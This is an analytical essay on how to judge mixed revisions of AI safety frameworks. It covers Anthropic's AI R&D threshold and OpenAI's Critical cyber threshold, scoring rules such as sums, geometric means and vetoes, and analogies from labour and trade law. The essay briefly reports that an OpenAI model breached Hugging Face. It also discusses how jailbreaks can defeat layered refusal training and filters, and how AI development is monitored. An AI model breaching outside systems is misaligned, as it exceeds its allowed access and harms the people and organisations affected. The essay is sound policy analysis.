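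Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

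### The filing of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it announced in its registration statement that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the statement's paragraph on the risk of accelerating research. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

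The determination is about unreleased models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the current policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings is sensible because benchmark results come in after the research that produced them. But the forecasts behind the determination are largely private, and Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

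The November determination does not strictly establish that Anthropic would have met AI R&D-5. Version 2.2 also allowed a projection to count, but it measured the growth of the world's most capable model against the average for 2018 to early 2024. The current policy compares Anthropic's pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with its fastest sustained progress before such help. The current example of a doubled year is an 81-fold gain, far below the old figure of 1,000-fold. Most of that gap comes from the old factor for improvements after initial training, which Anthropic estimated informally. Without that factor, the old figure is about 138-fold. The old rule on failing to rule out a threshold also matters, because a company that expects a doubling could hardly show that its next models were well short of one.

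If Anthropic had treated AI R&D-5 as met, the two policies would have had very different consequences.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least ASL-4, possibly more | ASL-3 remains, with plans for ambitious security research; RAND Security Level 4 is a recommendation to the industry |
| Argument about misaligned models | Affirmative case expected | Systematic alignment assessments planned; the "strong argument" is a recommendation to the industry |
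| Monitoring of AI development | Evidence for the affirmative case, where relevant | Plan to record critical activity and use AI to search for threats from people and AI systems |
| Going ahead without the required safeguards | Ruled out, unless Anthropic used the escape clause | Delay promised only in the two competitive situations |
| Reporting | Summaries of Capability and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports on progress and findings, subject to outside review |

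Version 2.2 attached its safeguards to individual models, so Anthropic could have kept Mythos 5.2 on the market if its assessment of that model was right. It would have had to define and meet the ASL-4 standard before training or deploying a model that reached AI R&D-5. The unreleased models behind the current speed-up would have been harder to accommodate, because if one had reached the threshold, even storing its weights would have required ASL-4 security.

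Under version 3.4, the main effect of the determination is that a set of plans comes due. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time it reaches this point. The monitoring plan is a gain, since version 2.2 had nothing as specific. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how well Anthropic was meeting its policy and what new security steps it was taking.

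The requirement for ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5 had lasted just under eleven months when Anthropic removed it. The determination came eight and a half months later. The trigger was close in hindsight, but *t* was still below 1, because Anthropic might have amended the clause in the meantime even without version 3.0. At one amendment a year, a clause has about a 49 per cent chance of surviving eight and a half months. In February, a reader who thought the threshold was ten years away would have given the clause a *t* of 6 per cent over the next year, while one who thought it was a year away would have given it 43 per cent. That sevenfold difference in the weight of the loss is enough to decide many verdicts.

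Preparation looks less important in this case than the general argument suggests. Karnofsky estimates that even if Anthropic had kept the requirement, it could not have been secure against states by November without more or less stopping other work. Keeping the requirement would have left it to choose between a pause, the escape clause and a late amendment.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

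OpenAI's April 2025 framework set a Critical level for cyber capabilities. A model could reach it by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For the High level, the framework describes the kinds of safeguards OpenAI needs before release. For the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development but doesn't specify them. Until OpenAI does so, its promise to halt development, described earlier, applies. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

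A reader who shared that expectation would have given the halt clause a low *t*, because an amendment would come first. OpenAI's two versions were sixteen months apart, which suggests a μ of about 0.75. If Critical models seemed five years away (λ = 0.2), the formula gives the clause about a 21 per cent chance of being triggered before OpenAI rewrote it.

In August 2026, sixteen months after publication, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level. The framework was supposed to be updated before that happened, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels OpenAI had imagined. OpenAI formally named Astra a Critical model in September. Publishing the rewrite changes the rules for later models, but the update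 still came too late for Astra.

The clause seems to have been in force when it mattered, but whether it was worth having is harder to judge. OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment and was holding back its largest planned run. Many workloads involving Astra or cyber research were also on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. These steps resemble what the clause demanded but stop short of a complete halt. It's unclear how far the clause caused them, because the breach of Hugging Face by another OpenAI model had just become public and OpenAI presented the measures as part of a wider tightening. The case is therefore better evidence about *t* than about *b*.

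It also shows the risk of leaving a distant clause unfinished. OpenAI had to work out what Critical safeguards should be while it was already building a model that might need them. A vague requirement at a distant level can do harm even when there seems to be plenty of time to fill it in. Adding a detailed standard to such a level deserves more credit than its low *t* suggests, because much of the standard's value comes from having it ready before it is needed.

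### How far to discount a distant clause

Both thresholds sat at the top of their developer's scale, yet both were reached within twenty months of the wording that set them, so a reader would have been wrong to dismiss them as remote. Anthropic amended its clause before its threshold was reached, while OpenAI was still rewriting its own when that happened.

The cases also count against the assumption that the two rates are independent. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4. OpenAI rewrote its framework because Critical models were near. Developers seem most likely to revise a clause when it is about to matter. There are good reasons for this as well as bad ones, since developers know more by then.

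A two-stage version of the formula can account for this. Suppose warning signs appear at a rate of 0.5 a year and, until they do, the developer amends the clause at a rate of 0.25 a year. The chance that the warning comes first is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67 per cent. After the warning, the trigger arrives at a rate of 1 a year. If the amendment rate stays at 0.25, the clause has an 80 per cent chance of surviving until the trigger, and *t* is 53 per cent with no time limit. If the amendment rate rises to 3, the chance of surviving falls to 25 per cent and *t* to 17 per cent.

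So the constant-rate formula probably overrates clauses that a developer will revisit as soon as they start to bind. That doesn't excuse a removal made after the warning, because by then λ is high and the clause would soon have applied. For a revision made at that point, the developer's recent statements about how close its models are to the top-level thresholds should carry more weight than a general belief that those thresholds are years away.

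None of this gives a general value for λ. I picked these two thresholds because models had reached them, or because their developers said so, and choosing thresholds that way makes triggers look too frequent. Suppose the frameworks of early 2025 contained 20 thresholds, and models reached two of them within 18 months. Counting all 20 gives two triggers in 30 threshold-years, a λ of about 0.07. Counting only the two that models reached gives two triggers in three threshold-years, a λ of 0.67, which is ten times too high.

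The two cases aren't independent either. They happened within months of each other, at companies building similar models with similar methods, during a period when METR found that progress at one of them was about twice as fast as before. A better estimate would start with every threshold in force on a chosen date, including those that no model has reached and those that developers have since quietly removed, and follow each one until it was triggered or amended. Even that estimate would reflect the past pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, a threshold that would have been four years away is now two years away.

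## Rules for combining gains and losses

Once a reader has estimated *b*, *s* and *t* for every change, the verdict still depends on how they combine the results. The examples so far mostly added them. People who build composite indices, which condense many measurements into one score for a country or an environment, have long argued over when adding is legitimate. Their alternatives to adding also apply to safety frameworks.

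In the table, *G* and *L* are still the sums of gains and losses, and *l* is *b* × *s* × *t* for one loss. For the geometric mean, *x* and *y* are the amounts of protection that the old and new texts give in one area of risk, and *w* is that area's weight.

| Rule | The revision strengthened the framework if | Can a gain offset a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | There are more gains than losses | Yes, one for one |
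| Weighted sum | *G* − *L* > 0 | Yes, without limit |
| Geometric mean | (*y*₁/*x*₁)^w₁ × (*y*₂/*x*₂)^w₂ × … > 1 | Yes, but less easily as protection in the losing area nears zero |
| Worst single change | There is a gain and no loss at all | No |
| Weighted sum with a veto | *G* − *L* > 0 and no single *l* exceeds a limit *v* | Only if the loss is no larger than *v* |
| Partial ordering | *G* − *L* > 0 for every set of weights the reader considers reasonable | Only if it does so under every such set |

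### Counting, and why ranks don't add up

Counting gains and losses requires only the direction of each change, but it gives every change equal weight. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that it can hide a lack of evidence for any other choice.

The best argument for ignoring the size of gains and losses is that estimates of size may be unreliable. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019), in *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, quote the economists Dasgupta and Weale, who compared living standards by rank because they didn't trust the magnitudes in many countries' data. A reader who distrusts every estimate of severity could defend counting gains and losses for the same reason.

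Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, defend a weighted form of counting. Each point gets a weight for its importance, and the weights sum to 1. The new text is judged better if the weight of the points it improves, plus half the weight of the unchanged points, is more than 0.5. The OECD handbook adds that no point should have more than half the total weight, because that point would then decide every comparison alone. This method still ignores the size of each change, so tightening one sentence of a reporting rule counts as much as creating the rule.

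Counting can also give inconsistent verdicts over a series of revisions. Suppose a reader scores three versions of a framework, where higher numbers mean more protection.

| | Biological safeguards | Cyber safeguards | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Version B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Version C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Judging each revision by whether it strengthens a majority of points can produce a cycle. If version B is stronger than A on two points out of three, and C is stronger than B on two out of three, both revisions count as strengthening, but A can still be stronger than C on two out of three. Welsch constructs the same kind of cycle with three pollutants over three periods in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. For a developer that revises its policy every few months, the verdict on a whole year could depend on whether a reader judges each revision separately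 or compares the first text with the last. A weighted sum avoids cycles as long as the reader keeps the same values throughout.

Researchers often call counting "non-compensatory", which is misleading here. Greco and colleagues start from a definition in which a method is non-compensatory if its result depends only on which points favour each option, not on how large the differences are. Counting meets that definition, but two trivial gains can still outweigh one disastrous loss. Someone who objects to trading safeguards against each other needs a rule that limits such offsets.

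Adding up ratings of gains and losses can give a verdict that depends on which numbers label the ranks. For example, if each change is rated from 1 for minor to 3 for major, a revision with two gains rated 2 and one loss rated 3 scores 2 + 2 − 3 = +1, so the framework counts as stronger. If the top rank is labeled 5 instead of 3, the order of the ranks stays the same, but the score becomes 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 and the framework counts as weaker.

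The verdict changed because the ratings give only an order. The mathematician Fred Roberts defines an ordinal scale as one that can be relabelled in any way that preserves the order. Adding ratings makes sense only if the distances between them also mean something, and the JRC's *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides, makes this a condition for meaningful averages. The six steps of bindingness and five levels of severity set out earlier are ordinal too, and multiplying them is no safer than adding them. A gain at step 4 and severity level 2 scores 8, less than the 10 for a loss at step 2 and level 5. If the reader renumbers the top three steps as 6, 7 and 8, the gain scores 12, more than the loss.

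Some verdicts don't depend on which numbers the ranks are given. If a reader can pair each loss with a different gain of the same or higher rank, the gains at least equal the losses, provided that changes of equal rank are about equal. Gains ranked 3 and 1 outweigh a loss ranked 2, because the gain ranked 3 exceeds the loss by itself. Two gains ranked 2 and a loss ranked 3 can't be paired this way in either direction, so the ranks alone can't settle that case.

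### Sums and geometric means

The weighted sum is by far the most common way to combine indicators, according to the OECD handbook. It suits a reader who has estimated every severity in the same unit, such as expected deaths. *N* then estimates the total change in expected harm, and changing the unit from deaths to thousands of deaths doesn't affect its sign.

When gains and losses have no common unit, the sign of the net change can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Welsch shows this with Dutch pollution data from 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. Their average fell from 258 to 255, which looks like an improvement. If phosphorus is measured in units a tenth as large, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

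The same thing could happen to a revision that prevents 20 expected deaths but adds $150 million in expected damage from cyberattacks. Subtracting the damage from the deaths prevented gives −130 if damage is measured in millions of dollars, but almost +20 if it is measured in billions. The reader has to say how much financial damage is as bad as one death. At $7.5 million per death the changes cancel out, and any higher figure makes the revision a strengthening. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Treating these as equivalent gives very roughly $100 million per person, although OpenAI probably didn't intend the definition as an exchange rate.

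The OECD handbook treats the weights in such a sum as trade-offs, not measures of importance. If someone gives biological safeguards twice the weight of reporting, the sum implies that they would accept losing one unit of biological protection for two units of reporting. People often misread this, and may double the weight only because they consider biological safeguards twice as important. Readers can test a weight by checking whether they would accept the exchange it implies.

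The strongest objection to adding up gains and losses is that a large enough gain in one area can offset any loss in another. Greco and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Giuseppe Munda, in which clean air makes up for a loss of drinkable water in an environmental index. Similarly, better cyber safeguards don't protect anyone from a pathogen. But the water example is convincing mainly because the last of the drinking water is worth far more than a surplus litre. That is a reason to place a higher value on the last units of protection, but it doesn't show that no exchange is ever acceptable.

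A geometric mean gives more weight to gains in the weakest areas. It has to be applied to levels of protection rather than to changes in them, because multiplying two losses, such as −2 and −3, gives a positive number. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both total 24, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's lowest scores by a point lifts its mean by 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the second country. If these were scores for four areas of risk in a framework, a revision that replaced the even scores with the uneven ones would leave the sum unchanged but cut the geometric mean by almost two-thirds.

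Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list this penalty for unevenness as an advantage of the geometric mean, citing the United Nations' Human Development Index as an example of its use. They also say the geometric mean is more robust to changes of scale. In the Dutch data, it falls in both sets of units. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give the same verdict when the units change. For quantities with a true zero but no common unit, such as loads of different pollutants, the geometric mean does, but the arithmetic mean does not.

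Multiplying the proportional changes across areas breaks down when an area has no protection, which is often the case. Suppose a revision drops one of four equally weighted areas and raises protection in the other three by 50 per cent. The three gains multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the revision is a net strengthening if the company's other policies preserve more than about 30 per cent of the old protection in the dropped area. If they preserve none, the product is zero, however large the gains are. If a revision instead adds an area that the old text ignored, the proportional gain is infinite, however small the new protection is.

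The geometric mean also depends only on proportional changes. With equal weights, doubling protection against minor fraud offsets halving protection against pandemics. The reader can correct this by giving pandemics a larger *w*, but that requires the same judgement of severity that the method seemed to avoid. A reader who has already measured the severity of different harms in the same unit therefore gains little from using the geometric mean.

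### The worst change and the veto

Judging a revision by its worst change means that every mixed revision counts as a weakening. Welsch describes the environmental equivalent, "ultra-strong sustainability", under which no asset may decline, down to individual species and fuels. This rule needs no index or weights, but Welsch rejects it because it would forbid any use of non-renewable resources. In a safety framework, it would stop a developer from replacing an outdated test with a better one if the old test did one thing that the new one doesn't.

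A softer version ranks the points by importance and judges the revision by the first one that changed. A reader who says that version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's policy because it removed the pause, whatever else it added, may be reasoning this way. Greco and colleagues cite proofs by Fishburn and Plott that, under mild assumptions, this is the only method that ignores the size of differences and still gives a complete, consistent ranking. But Greco and colleagues think it defeats the purpose of a composite index, because the top criterion can make all the others irrelevant. The proofs also don't justify ignoring size.

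A veto lets ordinary gains and losses offset each other but limits how bad any single loss may be. The idea comes from the ELECTRE methods, which the operations researcher Bernard Roy developed for decisions with several criteria. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* describes two tests for the claim that one option is at least as good as another. The criteria that support the claim must have enough combined weight (concordance), and no single criterion may count too heavily against it (non-discordance). Each criterion can have a veto threshold in its own unit, so people can set these limits without converting, for example, deaths into dollars.

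Roy's first test counts weighted votes and doesn't add up the sizes of gains and losses. The version in the table replaces that test with the sum *G* − *L*, but the veto works the same way. Suppose the gains are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the only loss is 0.9 and the veto limit is 0.8. The sum is +0.6, but the loss exceeds the limit, so the reader can't call the revision a strengthening.

ELECTRE tests the claim that the revision improved the framework separately from the claim that it weakened it. A veto blocks the first claim, and the second fails because the gains exceed the loss, so ELECTRE treats the two versions as incomparable. A reader who turns every veto into a negative verdict is applying a harsher rule than Roy's and should say so.

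A veto has two practical weaknesses. If the limit is 0.8, losses of 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite treatment, although nobody can estimate them that precisely. People can also avoid the limit by splitting a loss of 0.9 into rows of 0.5 and 0.4, or by removing a safeguard gradually over several revisions. Readers should therefore test overlapping losses together and measure gradual losses from a fixed earlier version. Even so, a veto seems the best fit for people who accept trade-offs in general but think that one protection, such as a pause before a catastrophic release, should never be traded away.

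### Partial orderings

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that a comparison need not produce a winner. In his lecture *Reason and Justice*, he says that sound reasoning can end in a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Such an ordering may still identify an option that no other option beats, even though it isn't better than all the rest. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, argues more broadly for building such gaps into the theory of choice.

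To judge a revision, the reader decides which weights are reasonable and checks whether *N* has the same sign under all of them. The earlier example from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy had a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 2 × *b*. If the reasonable values of *b* run from 0.3 to 0.6, *N* is always positive, so the policy became stronger. If they run from 0.1 to 0.4, *N* runs from −0.3 to +0.3, so there is no verdict.

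"No verdict" doesn't mean the two texts are equally good. If they were, any small extra gain would make the new one better. But with *b* between 0.1 and 0.4, an extra gain of 0.1 only shifts the range to −0.2 to +0.4, so there is still no verdict.

The rule lets a reader report the result honestly, but people can then dispute which weights are reasonable. No mixed revision gets a verdict if the reader allows every positive weight, and the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum if they allow only one set. A reader can also choose a wide range to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, so they should fix the range before calculating *N* and give a reason for each end.

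Some of the composite-index literature suggests what to report when the signs differ. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *σ-µ efficiency analysis*, calculate weighted sums over the whole set of admissible weights and report the mean and standard deviation. Welsch suggests trying many indices and showing how often the situation improves. It is useful to know that *N* is positive under 90 per cent of the weights, but this doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the framework became stronger. The share depends on how the reader spread the trial weights over the range, and placing more of them near one end would change it.

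### Safeguards that interact

Every rule that scores changes separately assumes that the value of one doesn't depend on the others. Economists call this preferential independence, and the OECD handbook describes it as a very strong condition. Its example is acid pollution, where several substances together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. The handbook adds that the size and direction of the error from ignoring such interactions are hard to determine, so a reader can't simply correct the total afterwards.

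Gains and losses in safeguards against misuse can't simply be added when an attacker has to get past more than one safeguard. Suppose refusal training stops 90 per cent of dangerous attempts and a separate filter stops 90 per cent of those that reach it. The share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If a revision lowers the first figure to 50 per cent and raises the second to 98 per cent, the share is 0.5 × 0.02, which is still 1 per cent. Someone adding up the changes would report a net loss of 32 percentage points.

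A sum can even rise when protection gets worse. If a later revision replaces the safeguards that stop 50 and 98 per cent of attempts with two that each stop 75 per cent, the sum rises from 1.48 to 1.50, but the share of attempts that get through both safeguards rises from 1 to 6.25 per cent.

The error can be large when a revision removes both of the original safeguards. Removing either one alone lets 10 per cent of attempts through instead of 1 per cent, an increase of 9 percentage points. A reader who scores each removal separately and adds the results gets an increase of 18 points. Removing both actually lets every attempt through, an increase of 99 points.

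The value of *p* for one safeguard depends on which others are in place. The simplest remedy is to treat all the safeguards against one kind of attack as a single row, work out how much gets through under the old text and under the new one, and score the difference.

These figures are correct only if the safeguards fail independently, which is often too optimistic an assumption. A universal jailbreak may defeat both the refusal training and the filter. If half of the attempts that get past the first 90 per cent safeguard also get past the second, 5 per cent get through instead of 1 per cent. If the two fail on the same attempts, 10 per cent get through and the second safeguard adds nothing.

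Correlation also affects which pair is better. If the stronger safeguard in the 50 and 98 per cent pair stops 98 per cent of all attempts when used alone, the pair lets through at most 2 per cent, however strongly the two safeguards' failures are linked. The two 90 per cent safeguards can let through as many as 10 per cent. So the revision makes no difference if failures are independent, but it is an improvement if one trick tends to defeat both safeguards.

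Adding a second filter built on the same training data as the first may deserve very little credit, because the two may fail together. A modest safeguard that works differently, such as checking customers' identities, may deserve more credit than its own success rate suggests. Developers rarely publish how often their safeguards fail together, so the reader usually has to assess the addition twice, once assuming that the safeguards fail independently and once assuming that they fail together.

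Other clauses work only in combination. Losing either a dangerous-capability test or the rule on how to respond to its result can remove the value of both, because the test prevents nothing if no one responds, and the rule can't be applied without a result.

### Whether reporting can replace a pause

Public reporting may replace a lost pause commitment by bringing outside pressure on the developer. But it may also lose much of its value when no rule requires anyone to act on what it reveals.

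The argument for replacement is that Anthropic could easily have avoided the old pause commitment, whereas a detailed report gives regulators, customers, journalists and staff something specific to act on. If Karnofsky is right that people write more candidly when a pause doesn't depend on their answer, removing the pause commitment improves the reports, and scoring the two changes separately undervalues the revision.

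Critics can reply that nobody has to apply outside pressure, and the developer doesn't have to respond to it. The developer may publish a frank account of a serious risk, receive a week of bad press and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund had this worry at first. Redactions weaken the pressure further, because outsiders can't easily campaign over evidence they haven't seen.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a developer has a model that it ought to hold back. It will do so only if the danger is discovered and someone then acts on it.

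| Framework | Danger comes to light | Developer then holds the model back | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause rule, no public report | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Public report, no pause rule, weak outside pressure | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Public report, no pause rule, strong outside pressure | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Public report and pause rule, weak outside pressure | 80% | 37% | 30% |

With these numbers, the report makes up for the lost pause if outside pressure succeeds in at least 19 per cent of the cases that come to light (15 divided by 80). Supporters of the exchange think the true success rate is higher, and critics think it is lower.

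The last row shows the interaction. Where pressure is weak, adding reports to a pause rule raises the chance of holding the model back by 15 percentage points, from 15 to 30 per cent. Without the rule, the same reports raise it by only 8 points. This supports the critics, but it assumes that staff report just as candidly when a pause depends on their answer. If the danger were revealed only half the time under the combined framework, the 30 per cent would fall to about 19, and reports would add much less to the rule. Karnofsky's point about candour therefore matters as much as the strength of outside pressure.

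The events of autumn 2026 provide some evidence, but not much for either side. Anthropic's August Risk Report clearly led to an outside review by METR. That review may have contributed to Anthropic's November determination and its pause in releases, but the published record doesn't show that it did. Three days before the review came out, Anthropic had already warned in a filing that the threshold was near.

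Even strong outside pressure works slowly, because Risk Reports come out months apart and pressure takes time to build after each one. This may be fast enough for a danger that grows gradually, such as increasing reliance on AI systems to do research. But it is too slow if someone steals a model's weights a week after training ends, because neither a report nor a later pause can get them back.

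## How employment and trade law judge mixed changes

Courts and public agencies have had to judge mixed packages for decades. An employer may offer higher basic pay but smaller weekend supplements, or several countries may replace their separate tariffs with a common one that is higher on some goods and lower on others. To decide whether the new package is worse than what it replaces, courts and agencies compare the two term by term, by subject group, or overall.

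### Term by term: equal pay

Julie Hayward was a cook in a British shipyard's canteen. A tribunal accepted that her work was equal in value to that of male colleagues whom the yard paid as skilled workers. Her basic pay and overtime rates were lower than theirs, but the yard argued that her sickness benefits and meal breaks made her contract as good as theirs overall. She lost in the tribunal and in two appeals before the House of Lords ruled in her favour in *Hayward v. Cammell Laird Shipbuilders Ltd* (1988). If "any term" of a woman's contract was less favourable than a similar term in the man's, the Equal Pay Act 1970 raised that term to match.

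Lord Mackay defined a term as a distinct part of a contract with enough content to compare its benefits with those of a similar part of another contract. Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal, in *Brownbill & Ors v St Helens & Knowsley Hospital NHS Trust* (2010), quoted his speech and Lord Goff's at length. Lord Goff argued partly from the wording of the Act, which also covered benefits missing from the woman's contract, such as the use of a car. That rule would hardly ever apply if everything an employer provides counted as a single term called "pay". He also thought that judges who began comparing packages would be on a "slippery slope", because almost any benefit counts as pay in a wide sense and they would have no clear place to stop.

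Two years later the European Court of Justice reached the same result for a more practical reason in *Douglas Harvey Barber v Guardian Royal Exchange Assurance Group* (1990), a case about pensions after redundancy. The court reasoned that if national courts had to add up every kind of benefit, they would find it hard to review pay at all, and the right to equal pay would be much less effective. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had argued that judges can check equality more easily in each component than in the total.

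In *Brownbill*, the tribunal applied this principle even though the women generally earned more per hour than the men. The five women, who worked for a hospital trust, had smaller supplements for unsocial hours than male drivers, porters and parking attendants. Health care assistants, for example, got time and two-thirds on Sundays, while the men got double time. The trust's spreadsheets showed that the women's higher basic pay generally more than made up the difference. The tribunal still held that the supplements were a less favourable term, and warned that comparing totals could hide sex discrimination. The Court of Appeal dismissed the trust's appeal, according to Employment Cases Update's *St Helens & Knowsley NHS Hospitals Trust v Brownbill & Ors* (2011).

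Suppose a woman's basic rate is £9 an hour and a man's is £7, and on Sundays she gets £15 an hour and he gets £14. Raising her Sunday rate to double time, to match his, gives her £18. If he can then claim her basic rate, he too gets £9 an hour and £18 on Sundays. Lord Goff accepted that this "leap-frogging" might occur, but replied that employers could defend a difference genuinely due to some material factor other than sex, and that Parliament could change the law if it wanted another result.

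### By subject group: German collective agreements

In Germany, an individual contract can depart from a binding collective agreement if the departure favours the worker. To decide this, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) compares groups of related rules, and in *5 AZR 551/17* (2018) it rejected comparing single rules or whole packages. Hours and pay form one group, because nobody can tell whether one is better for the worker without knowing the other.

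The claimant was a service technician whose job had moved from Deutsche Telekom to another company in 2007. The new employer's collective agreements applied to him because he was a union member, while his contract preserved Telekom's old agreements wherever they were more favourable. He used the old agreements to claim 4.19 minutes of paid rest for every hour worked and time off to make up for working on 24 and 31 December. The new agreements provided neither, but they included pay supplements of 50 per cent from noon on those two days and 100 per cent from six in the evening.

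A regional court had awarded him the time off for 2014 and 2015 because it treated work on those dates as a separate group. The Federal Labour Court put both benefits in the group for hours and pay, and he lost the whole case. He worked longer under the new agreements but earned considerably more every year, so the court called the old terms "ambivalent". Ambivalent terms can't displace a collective agreement. The court could have compared hourly pay, but a higher hourly wage doesn't show whether someone is better off with more money or more free time.

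The same approach can exclude a benefit from the comparison. In 1999 the printing company Burda Druck argued that a job guarantee outweighed two extra hours of unpaid work for its staff. According to a report that April in the weekly newspaper Jungle World, the court disagreed and held that a guarantee could not be part of the comparison, because judges had no means of deciding whether money or a job is worth more. Only the parties to the collective agreement could decide that.

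A worker facing dismissal might gladly make that exchange, and companies in difficulty have used such deals to save jobs. Unions can still agree to them under the ruling, but a court can't decide, at an employer's request, that the exchange is good for the workers.

### Overall: Australian workplace agreements

Australia's Fair Work Commission can approve a workplace agreement if employees would be "better off overall" than under the relevant award, which sets the legal minimum for their industry or occupation. This test dates from the Fair Work Act 2009, and an even exchange can't pass it. An even exchange could pass an earlier no-disadvantage test, under which an agreement failed if it reduced employees' terms and conditions on balance.

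The supermarket chain Coles had an agreement that raised basic hourly pay but cut the supplements for evenings, weekends and public holidays. A commissioner approved it in 2015, and Coles employee Duncan Hart and a meat workers' union appealed. In *Duncan Hart v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd* (2016), the Fair Work Commission's appeal bench looked at nine rosters, including two of Hart's, that his side had chosen because the employees working them seemed to lose most. Even by the calculations Coles relied on, basic wages on every roster were lower than under the award.

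Coles replied that the agreement had other benefits, and its consultant put a value on the less tangible ones, such as leave for victims of domestic violence and more control over working hours. The last column below shows how much of that value would have to be real to cover the lost wages.

| Roster | Yearly wage loss | Consultant's value of intangible benefits | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
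| Employee T | $2,854 | $5,727 | 50% |
| Employee JJ | $2,018 | $1,429 | 141% |
| Employee U | $3,506 | $6,936 | 51% |
| Employee G | $782 | $7,238 | 11% |
| Employee Q | $1,476 | $2,447 | 60% |
| Employee AA | $3,465 | $4,310 | 80% |
| Employee EE | $3,067 | $2,034 | 151% |
| Hart, May | $142 | $3,129 | 5% |
| Hart, September | $2,504 | $3,430 | 73% |

On these two figures alone, employees JJ and EE are worse off even if the consultant was entirely right. If the benefits were worth half her estimate, six of the nine rosters would leave employees worse off. The Commission thought her values were far too high. For instance, it doubted that the agreement's rules on hours and leave would make more than a minor difference to whether a student finished a qualification.

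The Commission also discounted benefits that employees might never use. Coles wanted to count blood donor leave and similar entitlements at half of what each would be worth to an employee who used it once a year, but it had no evidence for choosing half. If the Commission had needed to put a figure on these benefits, it would have assumed that much less than 10 per cent of staff used each one in a year. It also gave limited weight to future pay rises, because some employees would leave before receiving them and nobody knew how much award rates would rise.

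The "overall" test applied to each employee separately, so one person's gains could offset that person's losses but not someone else's. Gains for daytime staff therefore couldn't save the agreement. The Commission offered to let Coles keep it if the company promised extra pay for staff who worked many evenings and weekends, or limited those hours. The bench eventually quashed the approval, as the Fair Work Commission noted in a later case.

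Parliament amended the test in 2022. The Commission must now make a "global assessment", and it considers only reasonably foreseeable patterns of work. Hart would probably still have won, since people actually worked the rosters in his case.

### Overall: customs unions

Countries that form a customs union drop most tariffs on each other's goods and charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Article XXIV of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids them to make their duties and other trade rules higher or more restrictive "on the whole" than before. The original text gave no method for working this out. In 1994 governments agreed on one for tariffs, in the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXIV*. The secretariat of the World Trade Organization (WTO) compares the duties collected and the weighted average tariff, using import figures from an earlier representative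 period:

weighted average tariff = (*m*₁*τ*₁ + *m*₂*τ*₂ + …) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …)

Here *m* is the value of imports of one product and *τ* is the tariff on it. Suppose the members import $80 million of machinery at 10 per cent and $20 million of clothing at 30 per cent. Duties total $14 million, so the weighted average tariff is 14 per cent. The new union charges 8 per cent on machinery and 36 per cent on clothing. On the same imports, duties fall to $13.6 million and the weighted average to 13.6 per cent, so the union passes under this measure. The simple average of the two rates rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

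A well-known flaw of import weights is that a tariff high enough to stop all imports of a product gets a weight of zero, although it is the most restrictive of all.

Quotas, product standards and inspection rules have no rate to average. To put a quota on the same scale as a tariff, an analyst would have to estimate how much trade there would have been without the quota. For rules where "quantification and aggregation are difficult", the Understanding therefore says that examiners may need to look at individual measures, the products they cover and the trade they affect. It gives no method for turning those findings into a judgement "on the whole".

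A union that passes the overall test can still face complaints about individual tariffs. If the new clothing tariff exceeds a ceiling that a member had promised, the union has to negotiate compensation with the exporting countries, such as lower tariffs on other products. If the talks fail, the union can raise the tariff anyway, and those countries can withdraw concessions of about the same value.

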